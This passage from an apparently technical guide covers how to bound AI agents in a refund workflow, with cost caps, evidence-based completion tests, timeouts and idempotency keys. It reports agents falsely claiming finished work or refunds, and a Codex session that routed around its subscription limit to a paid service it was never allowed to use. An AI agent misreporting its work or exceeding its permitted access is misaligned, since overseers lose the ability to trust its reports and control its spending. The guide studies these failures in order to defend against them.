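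*Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses how many tools to take from a ranked list before the agent runs any of them. A set of tools scores 1 if it includes everything the task needs and 0 if it doesn't, and a penalty is then subtracted for each tool in the set.

Suppose each tool costs 0.12, and a task needs the first, second and fourth tools on the list.

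| Tools taken | Payoff |
|---|---|
| 2 | −0.24 |
| 3 | −0.36 |
| 4 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.40 |

After using two tools, an agent that looks only one step ahead stops because it expects a further loss from the next tool. The method instead compares stopping now with stopping at the best later point. In this example, continuing to the fourth tool is better than stopping after the second by 0.76. After the fourth tool, stopping is better than continuing by 0.12.

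The researchers calculated these differences for past tasks, where they knew which tools were necessary, and trained a simple classifier to predict whether to stop. It uses only what the harness would know in advance, such as relevance scores, costs and the number of tools taken so far. They weighted each training example by the payoff at stake, so in this case stopping after two tools counts as a much worse mistake than taking a fifth.

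Whether the agent should stop depends on both the probability that it has everything it needs and what the next tool would add and cost. Even an exact value for that probability would therefore not be enough to decide.

On 67 simulated retail tasks, the method earned more on average than any simpler rule.

| Rule | Equal tool costs | Widely varying costs |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the same number of tools | 0.277 | 0.196 |
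| Stop when the tools probably suffice | 0.352 | 0.244 |
| Take tools above a relevance cutoff | 0.376 | 0.267 |
| Take tools above a relevance-per-cost cutoff | 0.376 | 0.273 |
| Learned stopping rule | 0.400 | 0.298 |
| Best stopping point in hindsight | 0.513 | 0.419 |

Its lead over the two cutoffs is small enough to be due to chance. Four rules that needed no training did worse by 0.10 to 0.21 when the charge per tool was higher and costs varied widely. The relevance-per-cost cutoff had the highest average on 28 airline tasks.

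In live runs of the retail tasks, the learned rule gave the agent an average of 4.4 of the seven read-only tools. The agent succeeded on 67% of tasks, compared with 58% when it had all seven, but the test was too small to show a real difference. Leaving out a needed tool can greatly reduce success. When Feng and colleagues gave the agent exactly the tools it needed, it succeeded 67% of the time, and removing one of them cut this to 24%.

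A shop with a few cheap lookups probably doesn't need a learned rule and could use a cutoff on usefulness per dollar instead. The learned rule also chooses the tools before any of them run, so it can't react to results. The agent still needs the six-search rule in case the receipt archive is broken.

### Stopping too soon

Many agents stop with most of their budget unused. On AutoLab, a test with long tasks, *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) found that agents ended 65.6% of runs themselves, after using a median of 32% of the budget. In 86.7% of those runs, the agent finished by claiming that the work was complete. Unused budget doesn't prove that an agent stopped too soon, since more work might have gained little.

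In *SkillHorizon* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed 855 of its 1,050 long tasks, and it had submitted a final answer in 746 of those failures. In one task it stopped after completing 11 of 81 required pages and using 172 of its 1,715 allowed tool attempts. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research agent that wrote a hypothesis, ran no experiment and ended its run after about 65 seconds with "Ready for your next instruction". Many harnesses would record that run as finished.

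A false claim of success is worse than an early stop, because nobody knows there is work left to do. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight models. In one, the agent told a customer it had refunded $686 to their card, but the database had no record of a refund. False claims of success made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail cases, or about one in ten of all runs there. In telecom cases, where the simulated customer could check the result, they made up 3% of failures. This suggests independent checking helps, but the telecom tasks differed in other ways too.

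Agents also exaggerate how thoroughly they have worked. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files small enough to read in full. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

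Smyth and colleagues made these tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so the rates don't apply to all work. But false claims also appear in real use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Often the agent had done genuine work. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had uploaded its changes to the wrong place.

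### Completion tests that the agent cannot simply assert

Asking a second model whether the task is finished is unreliable. Advani tested five models as judges with several prompts, and none scored above 0.65 on AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Confident closing messages misled them. Reviewing the 10% of runs that the best judge found most suspicious would catch 13% of the false claims of success. A simple classifier trained on word patterns would catch 72%, though half of its warnings would be false alarms. The classifier also did much worse when trained on airline cases and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

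A model can do better when it has to compare each claim with the records. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that did this, guided by a list of common kinds of false claim. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its warnings were correct. The same model caught 60% when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. GPT-6 Astra is newer than Advani's judges, so the method may not explain the whole difference between the two studies' results.

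The harness doesn't need a judge when software can look up the results. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) describes a test for this case. The operator lists everything the agent must establish, and the agent can't change the list. The harness records every tool call and its result. To finish, the agent submits a value for each item, the tool results that support it and any calculation it used. Ordinary code then checks that those results exist, that the calls succeeded and that they concern the right subject and dates, and it repeats any calculation. If anything fails, the run continues and the agent receives the reason.

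Liu compared this test with an existing controller and with a language model that read the whole run. The agents started some tasks with all the necessary evidence and others with some of it missing or wrong.

| Who decides whether the task is finished | Stopped without support (of 66 incomplete starts) | Wrongly continued (of 66 complete starts) | Finished with support (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
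| Existing controller | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| Language model reading the whole run | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| Evidence test | 0 | 0 | 97 |

Compared with the controller, the evidence test added an average of 0.9 turns, 2.3 seconds and a quarter of a cent per run. But the tasks were artificial data lookups, and Liu designed most of the faults around requirements that the test checks. The zero therefore shows that the test works as intended, not that it would catch every false claim in a real shop. The test can't catch an unmet requirement that the operator forgot to list, or a false record produced by faulty record-keeping software.

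For the cracked grinder, the shop's list could require a successful $80 refund to the original card for order 4417, followed by an email to the customer stating the same amount. The harness should check the payment system rather than accept the sentence "Refunded $80". If a false refund claim occurs in one run in ten and costs the shop $10, this check saves an average of $1 a run and costs almost nothing.

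The harness should end a run once it passes. *Termination Lag* (2026) cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that coding agents can write a correct fix and then lose it through later edits. A refund agent that continues after a successful payment could pay again.

An agent that can't pass the test also needs a way to stop, or it will search a broken archive until its budget runs out. The harness should accept "unresolved" as a separate outcome, with a list of what the agent tried. After six useless searches for the postage receipt, the agent can mark the $6 claim unresolved and leave it to an employee.

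## Setting and enforcing a budget

A budget stops a runaway agent only if it covers every way the agent can spend and software checks it before the agent spends. The shop can set a budget from price lists and records of earlier runs, without relying on the model's confidence. Telling the agent about its budget can help it plan, but agents overspend too often for the shop to rely on that.

### What each limit catches

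An operator can limit an agent's steps, tokens, spending, calls to a particular tool, or sub-agents (agents that it starts to work on parts of a task). These are possible limits for one refund case.

| Limit on each run | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | The agent rereads the same order all day | One step that starts an expensive job |
| 500,000 tokens | The agent reasons endlessly or reads enormous records | Charges for tools, and a switch to a model with higher prices |
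| $2 of running cost | Any mix of expensive requests | Charges that the count leaves out, and cheap actions that do harm |
| 3 emails | The agent sends a customer the same message again and again | The same message through another tool |
| 2 sub-agents | One agent turns into hundreds | One sub-agent that runs for hours |

Steps are easy to count, but their number is a poor guide to cost because the harness usually resends the whole conversation with every request. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a run of 20 steps sends 420,000 input tokens, and a run of 40 steps sends 1,640,000, nearly four times as many. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, but this only reduces the problem. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* therefore also recommends limiting how fast the conversation grows.

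Agents can also fit more work into each step when they have fewer steps. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained agents to work within step limits. Three of the trained agents made about 1.9 tool calls per step with 10 steps, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with 32 steps. Halving the number of steps therefore doesn't halve the number of calls.

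A spending limit on each agent does little to control total spending when many run at once. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that Peter Steinberger, an engineer at OpenAI, deliberately ran about 100 copies of the coding agent Codex on one project for 30 days. OpenAI covered the bill. Each copy cost about $430 a day, so a daily limit of $500 per copy would not have stopped any of them, even though together they cost more than $43,000 a day.

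### Limits within limits

AWS recommends separate limits for one pass through the loop, one task and one day. A further limit on the whole account also covers spending by the shop's other programs and by anyone using stolen keys. Suppose the refund agent handles 200 cases a day at an average running cost of 6 cents each, or $12 a day. The shop could choose the following limits.

| Scope | Limit on running cost | What it is for |
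|---|---|---|
| One request to the model | 20 cents | An enormous record or an endless reply |
| One run | $2 | A loop in one case |
| One day | $50 | A fault that affects many cases at once |
| The whole account, one month | $600 | Spending that stays too high for weeks |

A wider limit, such as a daily one, adds protection only if it is lower than the total that the narrower limits allow. With a limit of $2 per run, the 200 runs of an ordinary day can cost at most $400, so a daily limit of $400 would add nothing on such a day. A daily limit of $50 leaves room for a day four times as expensive as usual, but stops the agent early if the order database breaks and every run starts to loop.

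Once the agent reaches the daily limit, it can't serve any customer, so the limit on each run also prevents one bad case from using up everybody else's budget. The shop should keep a small separate budget for urgent messages. Otherwise, other cases could use up the day's money, and the customer whose grinder gets very hot might receive no warning. AWS suggests slowing agents down as they approach a daily limit and cutting off only the individual runs that go wrong. It also recommends putting the checks outside the agent's loop, where a prompt injection can't get the agent to bypass them.

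### Alerts and balances that refill

After a budget alert, the agent keeps spending until somebody acts. Cloud alerts can also arrive late. AWS's budget tools use billing data that can be up to 24 hours old, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). AWS's activity log records a server launch within minutes, so an alert on the launch comes much sooner than an alert on its cost.

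Morales, in *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000 bill despite $7 budget*, reports that an attacker found a forgotten public key and used it to send 60,000 requests. The bill also exceeded the customer's $1,400 spending cap. Tech & Business adds that the account received an upgrade when it crossed a $1,000 threshold, and that the customer did not have to pay. Thresholds do not limit spending if crossing one raises the next.

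A prepaid balance of $50 limits the loss to $50 until somebody turns on automatic top-ups. After that, the only limit is whatever the bank card allows.

### Checking after each request

The simplest way to enforce a budget is to add up the cost after each request and stop when the total reaches the cap. In *Budgets*, a worked example for Anthropic's platform, Avilla (2026) gave a research agent a cap of ten cents and asked it for a brief on a software market. The platform compares the total with the cap between requests, so a request that takes the total past the cap still finishes. The agent stopped at 12 cents, after 11 tool calls.

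A two-cent overshoot doesn't matter, but the overshoot grows with the price of each request and the number of requests in progress. If a request can cost up to 20 cents and five sub-agents each have one in progress, the run could exceed its cap by almost $1.

An operator can set this kind of cap only when creating the session. The operator can raise or lower the cap later, but cannot restore it after removing it.

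### Reserving the money first

The alternative is to set aside the most that a request could cost before sending it. The harness counts the input tokens, assumes the highest price for each, adds the cost of the longest reply it will allow, and sends the request only if

spent + reserved + worst case ≤ budget.

When the reply arrives, the harness records the actual cost and releases the rest.

OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) works through an example with invented prices. A customer asks when an order will arrive, and the agent has a budget of $0.02 to answer. The request contains 1,200 input tokens at up to $8 per million, and the reply can have up to 250 tokens at $20 per million. The worst case is

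(1,200 × $8 + 250 × $20) / 1,000,000 = $0.0146.

The first request could cost at most $0.0146, which is within the $0.02 budget, so the harness allows it. The request actually costs $0.01, because some of the input is billed at a lower price and the reply has 200 tokens. The remaining $0.01 doesn't cover another worst case of $0.0146, so the harness blocks the next request.

The refused request might well have fitted within the budget, since a second reply that cost the same as the first would have used exactly the remaining cent. A run can therefore end with almost the maximum cost of one request unspent. The shop can allow for this by setting the budget above its expected spending. In the example, a budget of $0.0246 would have been enough to allow the second request.

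The total stays within the budget only if no request costs more than the worst-case amount reserved for it. OpenAI's controller checks that the reply came from the expected model at the expected service level, and it blocks the run if the actual cost exceeds the reservation. When a request times out, the provider may still finish it and charge for it, so the controller keeps the reservation and ends the run. It also requires the operator to turn off automatic retries, because each retry could add an unreserved charge.

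Checking the budget after each model request is good enough when a request costs a cent or two. Payments to customers need a reservation beforehand, because a single payment could exceed the budget by $9,000.

### Parallel workers and charges outside the count

Reserving works only if no two workers can reserve the same money. Suppose the shop has paid out $940 of its $1,000 daily limit, and two workers check the total at the same moment. Each finds $60 left and pays a $60 refund, which brings the total to $1,060. To prevent this, a worker has to check the total and reserve the money in a single operation. A lock is enough within one program, but OpenAI notes that several workers need a shared store that does both in one step.

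The shop can avoid the shared store by dividing the budget in advance. Five sub-agents with 40 cents each can't spend more than $2 between them, but one may run out while another has money left.

A cap also limits only the charges it counts. Anthropic's session cap counts the tokens of every sub-agent but no other charges. OpenAI's controller leaves out storage and the fees for tools such as web search. At one cent per search, an agent that makes 300 searches spends $3 that a $2 token cap would not count. The shop can add these fees to the count or limit calls to each tool. OpenAI also offers project-wide spending limits but warns that they may not take effect immediately.

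### Running costs and payments need separate budgets

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's internal budget, for computing, from its external budget, for the resources its actions commit in the world. The refund agent spends about 6 cents on computing to decide on an $80 refund. A single $100 budget for both would let the agent waste almost $20 on computing before issuing the refund, while a single $2 budget would block the refund.

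External budgets often need to be set in several units. A simulated warehouse in the BAGEN tests had limits on money, time and storage space. The shop's existing limits on payments and emails are external budgets too.

Near the end of a run, a cap on computing can stop the agent after it makes a payment but before it sends the email. Before each payment, the harness should check that enough of the computing budget is left to finish. If writing and sending the email takes two requests at up to 2 cents each, the harness should reserve 4 cents.

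Some commitments, such as a server rented by the hour, keep costing money after the agent has stopped, even if nobody is using them. The harness should reserve enough money for the whole rental before launching the server, and shut the server down when the rental period ends.

### Three runaway bills

The DN42 case shows why a cap on tokens isn't enough. DN42 is a network that hobbyists run, mostly on small rented servers. Lan Tian (2026), in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, describes how an operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning the network. According to InfoQ's summary, the agent chose five servers with 48 processors each, plus load balancers and other services, and then repeated the setup several times. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30, which it later reduced to $1,894. Members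 of the network estimated that a server for $5 a month could have done the job.

Almost no limit on the model's own costs would have prevented this spending, because the money went on servers. A rule against launching large servers would have blocked the first request, before AWS charged anything. A billing alert could have arrived after most of the money had been spent.

In the second case, the agent failed at a task that nobody had capped. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells the case from a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. A financial company used an agent to reconcile its accounts. A corrupted value made one of the agent's tools fail, and the agent kept trying to correct it. In less than an hour, it made more than 15,000 calls, which cost about $50,000, or roughly $3.30 each.

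At that rate, the agent would have spent more than $4,000 even if somebody had answered an alert within five minutes. A cap of $100 per run, with the money reserved in advance, would have stopped it after about 30 calls. But the agent could also write to live billing databases, and it disrupted real transactions. Read-only access would have prevented that disruption, while a spending cap would only have shortened it.

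In the third case, the limit worked but covered only one account. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a Codex user describes giving ten sessions a large batch of images and videos in July 2026. The sessions ran on a subscription and were told to keep working until the batch was complete. When a session reached the subscription's limit, it wrote its own program to use OpenAI's pay-per-use service, which cost $453 in one day. The instructions had banned the ChatGPT website but didn't mention the paid service, which the user had never planned to use and so hadn't thought to forbid.

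| Incident | Bill | A limit that would have stopped it | Cost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DN42 scan | $6,531 | No large servers | $0 for servers |
| Accounting agent | About $50,000 | $100 per run | At most $100 |
| Accounting agent | About $50,000 | 200 calls per run | About $670 |
| Codex sessions | $453 | No access to keys for the paid service | $0 |
| Codex sessions | $453 | $20 a day on the paid account | About $20 |

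None of these limits requires an estimate of whether the agent is right.

### Choosing the size of a cap

To set a cap for each run, the shop needs to know what ordinary runs cost. It can record the cost of 1,000 runs with only an emergency ceiling of $20 on each, because a single loop could otherwise cost more than all the other runs together. Suppose five runs loop until they reach the ceiling and the other 995 finish. Of the 995, about 100 cost more than 12 cents, 10 cost more than 40 cents, two cost more than $1, and the most expensive costs $1.80.

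A low cap cuts off some runs that would have finished. Suppose each such run costs the shop $5 because an employee has to take over the case. A high cap lets each run that gets stuck in a loop waste more money.

| Cap | Good runs cut off | Cost of taking them over | Spent on the five loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 cents | 100 | $500 | $0.60 | $500.60 |
| 40 cents | 10 | $50 | $2 | $52 |
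| $1 | 2 | $10 | $5 | $15 |
| $2 | 0 | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| $20 | 0 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

The best of these caps is $2, five times the 99th-percentile cost of 40 cents. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a guide to unenforced budgets that the model sees, suggests starting at the 99th percentile of uncapped runs and then testing higher and lower values. A hard cap at the 99th percentile would cut off one good run in every hundred, which is too many when each run costs so little.

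The calculation changes if the harness pauses runs instead of ending them. When Avilla's agent reached its ten-cent cap, it had written nothing, so ending the run would have wasted its searches. The platform kept its files and conversation, so after Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent continued from the same point and finished at $1.83. In the refund example, suppose it costs $1 for an employee to review a paused case and raise its cap, instead of $5 to take the case over. The lower cap is then better, because the total falls to $7 with a cap of $1 and stays at $10 with a cap of $2.

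Estimating a high percentile takes many runs. By the same calculation as for error rates, the shop needs 299 runs to be 95% sure of seeing at least one above the true 99th percentile. The shop should repeat the measurement after any change to the model or its instructions.

The table is based on loops being rare and unrelated, but a broken database could make all 200 of a day's runs loop, which would cost $400, possibly more than the shop can afford. Lowering the cap on each run would reduce the loss, but it would also cut off good work on every ordinary day. The $50 daily limit caps the loss without cutting off that work. The shop should therefore base the daily limit on the largest loss it can accept, and the per-run cap on the cost of ordinary work.

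### Telling the agent its budget

An advisory budget is meant to let the agent wrap up its work instead of stopping partway through. With Anthropic's task budgets, the model sees a running count of the tokens it has left. Anthropic calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap" because Claude may exceed it when interrupting an action would be more disruptive than finishing it.

The countdown counts each token once, even though the provider charges again for text that is resent. In Anthropic's example, a security review has a budget of 100,000 tokens. Claude writes 5,000 tokens, reads a 2,800-token result and writes 4,000 more, then reads a 1,200-token result and writes 6,000. The countdown falls by 19,000, to 81,000. The harness also resends the earlier conversation each time, but this doesn't lower the countdown. If a harness subtracts the resent text as well, it will show Claude too small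 a number, and Claude will finish too early.

A budget that is clearly too small can make Claude refuse the task, reduce its scope or stop with a partial result. If this happens, Anthropic advises raising the budget before looking for other causes. The minimum budget is 20,000 tokens, so the feature suits long jobs better than a refund case that takes 8,000.

A budget that an agent doesn't know about affects it only when the agent reaches the limit. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on hard research questions with different limits on web searches and page visits. In one version, a note after each tool result showed the agent how many calls it had used and how many remained.

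| Limit per tool | Agent sees what remains | Average searches | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 7.9 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | No | 13.8 | 10.5% | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | No | 14.2 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 8.5 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

Raising the limit from 30 to 100 added less than half a search per run on average, because most runs ended before reaching either limit. With the note and a limit of 10, the agent did about as well as it did without the note at a limit of 100, and cost 31% less. But at a limit of 10, the note itself raised the cost from 5.2 to 6.8 cents and led to more correct answers.

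With a limit of 100, the gains on these questions were only one to two percentage points, but they appeared in all three models that Liu and colleagues tested. A stated budget can also have the opposite effect. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, small models kept searching until the deadline.

### Whether agents know what they will need

To plan how it uses a budget, an agent has to estimate how much more a task will take. The BAGEN study tested this ability with runs recorded without a budget. It replayed each run up to every turn and asked the model either to estimate a range for the resources still needed or to judge the task impossible. The study covered five models in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, web research, software repairs and the warehouse.

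In all 20 combinations, models underestimated how much more budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. They were also slow to predict failure. In failed runs, after using 60% of the budget, models still predicted more than 70% of the time that success was possible. Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at these forecasts.

Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping a run at the first "impossible" would save 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, but lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what a run costs and what a success is worth. Suppose a shop's agent fails on 300 of 1,000 refund cases, each after using 6 cents of tokens, and early stopping saves half of that. The shop saves $9, but if the success rate falls by three points, it loses 30 good outcomes, or $300 at $10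 each. If each run were a coding job that cost $50, the same rule would save $7,500, and it would pay off as long as each lost success was worth less than $250.

The harness can roughly forecast the remaining cost without asking the model by multiplying the average cost per turn so far by the number of turns left. In the warehouse, where every run had 12 turns, this method was often about as accurate as the models' forecasts of spending, but the models were usually better at forecasting storage space. In an ordinary refund case, nobody knows how many turns are left, but the shop has records of how many turns similar cases took.

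### Training agents to stay within a budget

Lamb and colleagues, from Apple and the University of Oxford, tested whether training can solve the problem. They used two small models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on simulated tasks involving everyday apps. At every turn, the agent read its total budget and how much was left. Before training, the larger model completed 37% of tasks within a budget of 36 steps. When the budget was set in tokens, it stayed within budget in fewer than half of its runs.

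The training methods differed in what happened when the agent overspent.

| When the agent overspends in training | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|
| The run ends at the limit | 7.6 points |
| The run continues but scores 0, even if it succeeds | 3.3 points |
| The run continues but scores −1, even if it succeeds | 6.0 points |
| The penalty grows with the size of the overspend and how often it happens | 2.9 points |

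The gap is in the share of tasks the agent completed within budget, averaged over many budgets. Letting a run continue past the limit probably helps because the agent also learns from what it does beyond that point. Agents trained with a score of −1 generally overspent least often but completed fewer tasks, perhaps because they became too cautious near the limit.

The better methods also worked for budgets the agents had not seen in training and for a new set of personal-assistant tasks. No method made the agents comply every time, so the harness still has to enforce the limit.

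### What a cut-off run loses

Larger models also use up their budgets without producing a result. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models jobs with millions of items, such as judging how well products matched shoppers' searches. Each run had ten hours and 5 million tokens, with output tokens counting double and cached input tokens counting a tenth. These limits were far too low for the model to process every item itself, so the agent had to build something that used less of the budget, such as a small program.

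The agents knew that the harness would end the run at the limit, and they had tools for checking what remained. The harness still cut off 21 of the 60 runs at the token limit, and eight of those had not delivered the required file. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol noted that it should watch the budget, then started a script that labelled thousands of items through paid requests, and the budget ran out soon afterwards. A limit on what one script may spend would have returned control to the agent while it still had money to finish.

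Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs without the cut-off. The scores below are averages over two runs. For recognising AI-written text, a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model and job | With the cut-off | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, recognising AI-written text | 0.713 | 0.929 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recognising AI-written text | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extracting product details | 0.184 | 0.386 |
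| GPT-5.6 Sol, judging search results | 0.198 | 0.272 |

Some of this improvement may be luck, because the researchers repeated only the runs that had been going badly enough to hit the limit. Most agents also had other problems. With the cut-off, 48 of the 60 runs scored clearly below what the same model did when judging items one at a time, and 47 still did without it. One agent stopped with about 99% of its tokens unused because it had read the first 49 lines of a file and concluded there were no more.

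Still, eight runs used their whole budget and delivered nothing. An operator can prevent this by requiring the agent to produce a complete but simple result first, then improve it with the remaining money. The refund agent, for example, would fill in its hand-off form as it works. If the harness then stops the run at $2, the employee who takes over can continue from the last lookup.

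## Setting timeouts and stopping safely

A run can get stuck while well within its budget, because waiting for a payment call that never returns uses no tokens. A timeout ends the wait, and the shop can set the timeout from records of how long good runs take, without using the model's confidence. But the bank may still make the payment after the timeout. The same can happen when someone stops a run by hand, so the shop also has to control what happens to actions already under way.

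### Three clocks

Suppose the agent needs 40 seconds to handle a $900 refund but waits three hours for the manager's approval. Its working time is 40 seconds, and its clock time is three hours and 40 seconds. A ten-minute limit on clock time would end the run during the wait, but the same limit on working time would not.

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing AI models, measures both. According to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, working time excludes time spent waiting for a person's approval, waiting for a free connection to the model, and retrying failed model requests. One example combines a limit of 10 minutes of working time with 30 minutes of clock time. The clock limit is necessary because Inspect doesn't track everything an agent does. For instance, it doesn't count commands that keep running in the background during a wait, so a run can last much longer than its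 working limit. The refund agent's clock limit has to allow for a manager who is slow to respond, so the shop might set it at a day.

A third clock measures the time since the run last made progress. OpenClaw's *Command queue*, part of the documentation for an open-source agent that people control through chat apps, describes such a clock. A successful tool call resets it, but a failed call or a retry of the same model request doesn't. An agent that retries a broken payment tool every ten seconds therefore can't keep its run going indefinitely. One that keeps successfully rereading the same order could, so the shop also needs the other two clocks.

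### Setting a limit from recorded runs

According to AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, Amazon first decides what share of good calls it is willing to cut off, such as 0.1%. It then sets the timeout at the duration that 99.9% of past calls stayed below.

The shop can do the same for whole runs. Suppose it has records of 10,000 refund runs that finished properly and 50 that hung. As before, cutting off a working run costs the shop $5. Each minute of a hung run costs it 20 cents, because a customer is waiting in the chat.

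| Limit on working time | Sound runs cut off | Cost of taking them over | Cost of waiting for hung runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 500 | $2,500 | $10 | $2,510 |
| 2 minutes | 100 | $500 | $20 | $520 |
| 5 minutes | 10 | $50 | $50 | $100 |
| 10 minutes | 1 | $5 | $100 | $105 |
| 15 minutes | 0 | $0 | $150 | $150 |

Five minutes is the cheapest limit here, and ten is nearly as good. Software defaults can be much longer. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* gives a default of 20 minutes for an agent's step in an automated workflow and six hours for other jobs. A 20-minute limit would cost the shop $200.

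As with budgets, the shop has to collect these records without a tight limit. It needs about 3,000 runs to be 95% sure of seeing at least one above the true 99.9th percentile. AWS's *GENREL03-BP02 Implement timeout mechanisms on agentic workflows* recommends allowing for rare delays, such as waiting for a server to start, and rounding the result up.

A timeout that is too short can turn a slowdown into an outage. Suppose the bank usually replies within four seconds and the harness times out after five. If the bank slows to six seconds, every call times out and the harness resends it, which doubles the load on a bank that is already slow.

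### Retries and nested limits

Retries multiply the time a call can take. Three attempts of 30 seconds each, with pauses of two and four seconds between them, can last 96 seconds. If the harness runs the whole tool call up to three times, and the model requests the payment three times, there can be 27 attempts, which take at least 13.5 minutes if they all time out. The shop should let only one layer retry. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* also recommends a maximum number of retries or a maximum total time.

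Inner limits must be shorter than outer ones. Another Inspect example puts a three-minute limit on each command inside a 15-minute limit on the task. If a command hangs, the agent loses three minutes and has 12 left to try something else. Without the inner limit, one hung command could use up the whole run.

The outer limit can still interrupt an action that starts too late. If a payment can take 96 seconds and the email after it another 20, the harness shouldn't start the payment with less than two minutes left. This is the same precaution as reserving money for the email before paying.

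### What a timeout leaves unknown

Suppose the harness sends a bank a request to refund a customer $80. The bank pays, but its reply gets lost, and the harness reports a timeout after 30 seconds. The agent would see the same error if the request had never arrived or if the bank were still working on it. Sending the refund again would give the customer $160 in this case, but giving up would leave the customer with nothing if the request had never arrived.

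A careful agent checks the payment record before trying again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested whether this is enough to prevent duplicate actions. Across 25,930 runs, nine models worked with simulated services such as billing, email and ticketing. Li introduced faults and compared the agents' actions with a complete record of what each service had done. The table shows how often the six strongest models caused a duplicate action.

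| What happened | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The service acted, but its reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| The service acted but reported an error | Server error | 8% |
| The service acted 90 seconds after the request | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% |

These rates cover only runs with a fault, so they don't measure how often real payments go wrong. The instructions also told the agents to do everything exactly once, and weaker models made more duplicates without that reminder.

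Better checking can't solve the problem of late actions. Suppose an agent always resends a refund within ten minutes if the bank never received it. Now suppose the bank did receive the first request but takes an hour to process it. The payment records look the same for those ten minutes, so the agent resends the refund and the customer is paid twice. Li proved that any rule based only on checking has this problem unless there is a known limit on how long the service can take.

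Waiting works when there is such a limit. When the delay was always 90 seconds, the action happened exactly once in 99% of runs if the harness waited at least two minutes before checking. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting for up to an hour achieved this in only 84% of runs. Agents were bad at deciding for themselves how long to wait. All 123 that waited at least a minute before resending a late request still caused a duplicate, nearly always because the records they checked were out of date.

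The strongest models caused fewer duplicates when they had no records to check (13%) than when they had them (28% to 31%). When they couldn't check, they usually asked a person. An unknown payment outcome is therefore a good reason to ask, and the harness can detect one from the error alone, however confident the agent is. The harness can't rely on the agent's own report instead, because agents reported success in 90% of the runs with duplicates.

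### An identifier for each refund

The standard solution is an idempotency key, a unique identifier that lets the bank recognise a repeated request. Before the first attempt, the harness creates a key such as "claim-812-refund", saves it and sends it with the request. The bank pays $80 and stores the result under that key. After the timeout, the harness resends the request with the same key. The bank finds the key and returns the stored result instead of paying again.

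The harness can resend the request without knowing what happened to the first one. If the bank never received the first request, the second one pays the refund. If the bank is still processing the first, only one takes effect because both have the same key.

When Li gave every service support for idempotency keys, duplicates from late actions fell from 61% to 9% of runs, and duplicates from double delivery fell from 74% to 7%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried, for example by adding "-retry1". None of the 432 late requests that agents resent with the original key caused a duplicate. The harness should therefore create the key and overwrite any key the model supplies.

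The key has to identify the refund, not the attempt. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds it from the agent's ID, the type of action, its contents and a block of time. With one-hour blocks, an attempt at 10:59 and a retry at 11:01 would have different keys, and the bank could pay twice. A customer with two cracked lids might be owed two identical $20 refunds in the same hour, and the second would look like a repeat. A key based on the claim number avoids both problems.

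Keys can also expire. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, a repeated key returns the first result for 24 hours by default. If a run resumes after a weekend, the same key could trigger a second payment, so the harness should check the payment record first. If the bank doesn't accept keys, the harness should wait out the bank's longest processing time and then check the record, or pass the case to an employee.

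### An agent that ignored "stop"

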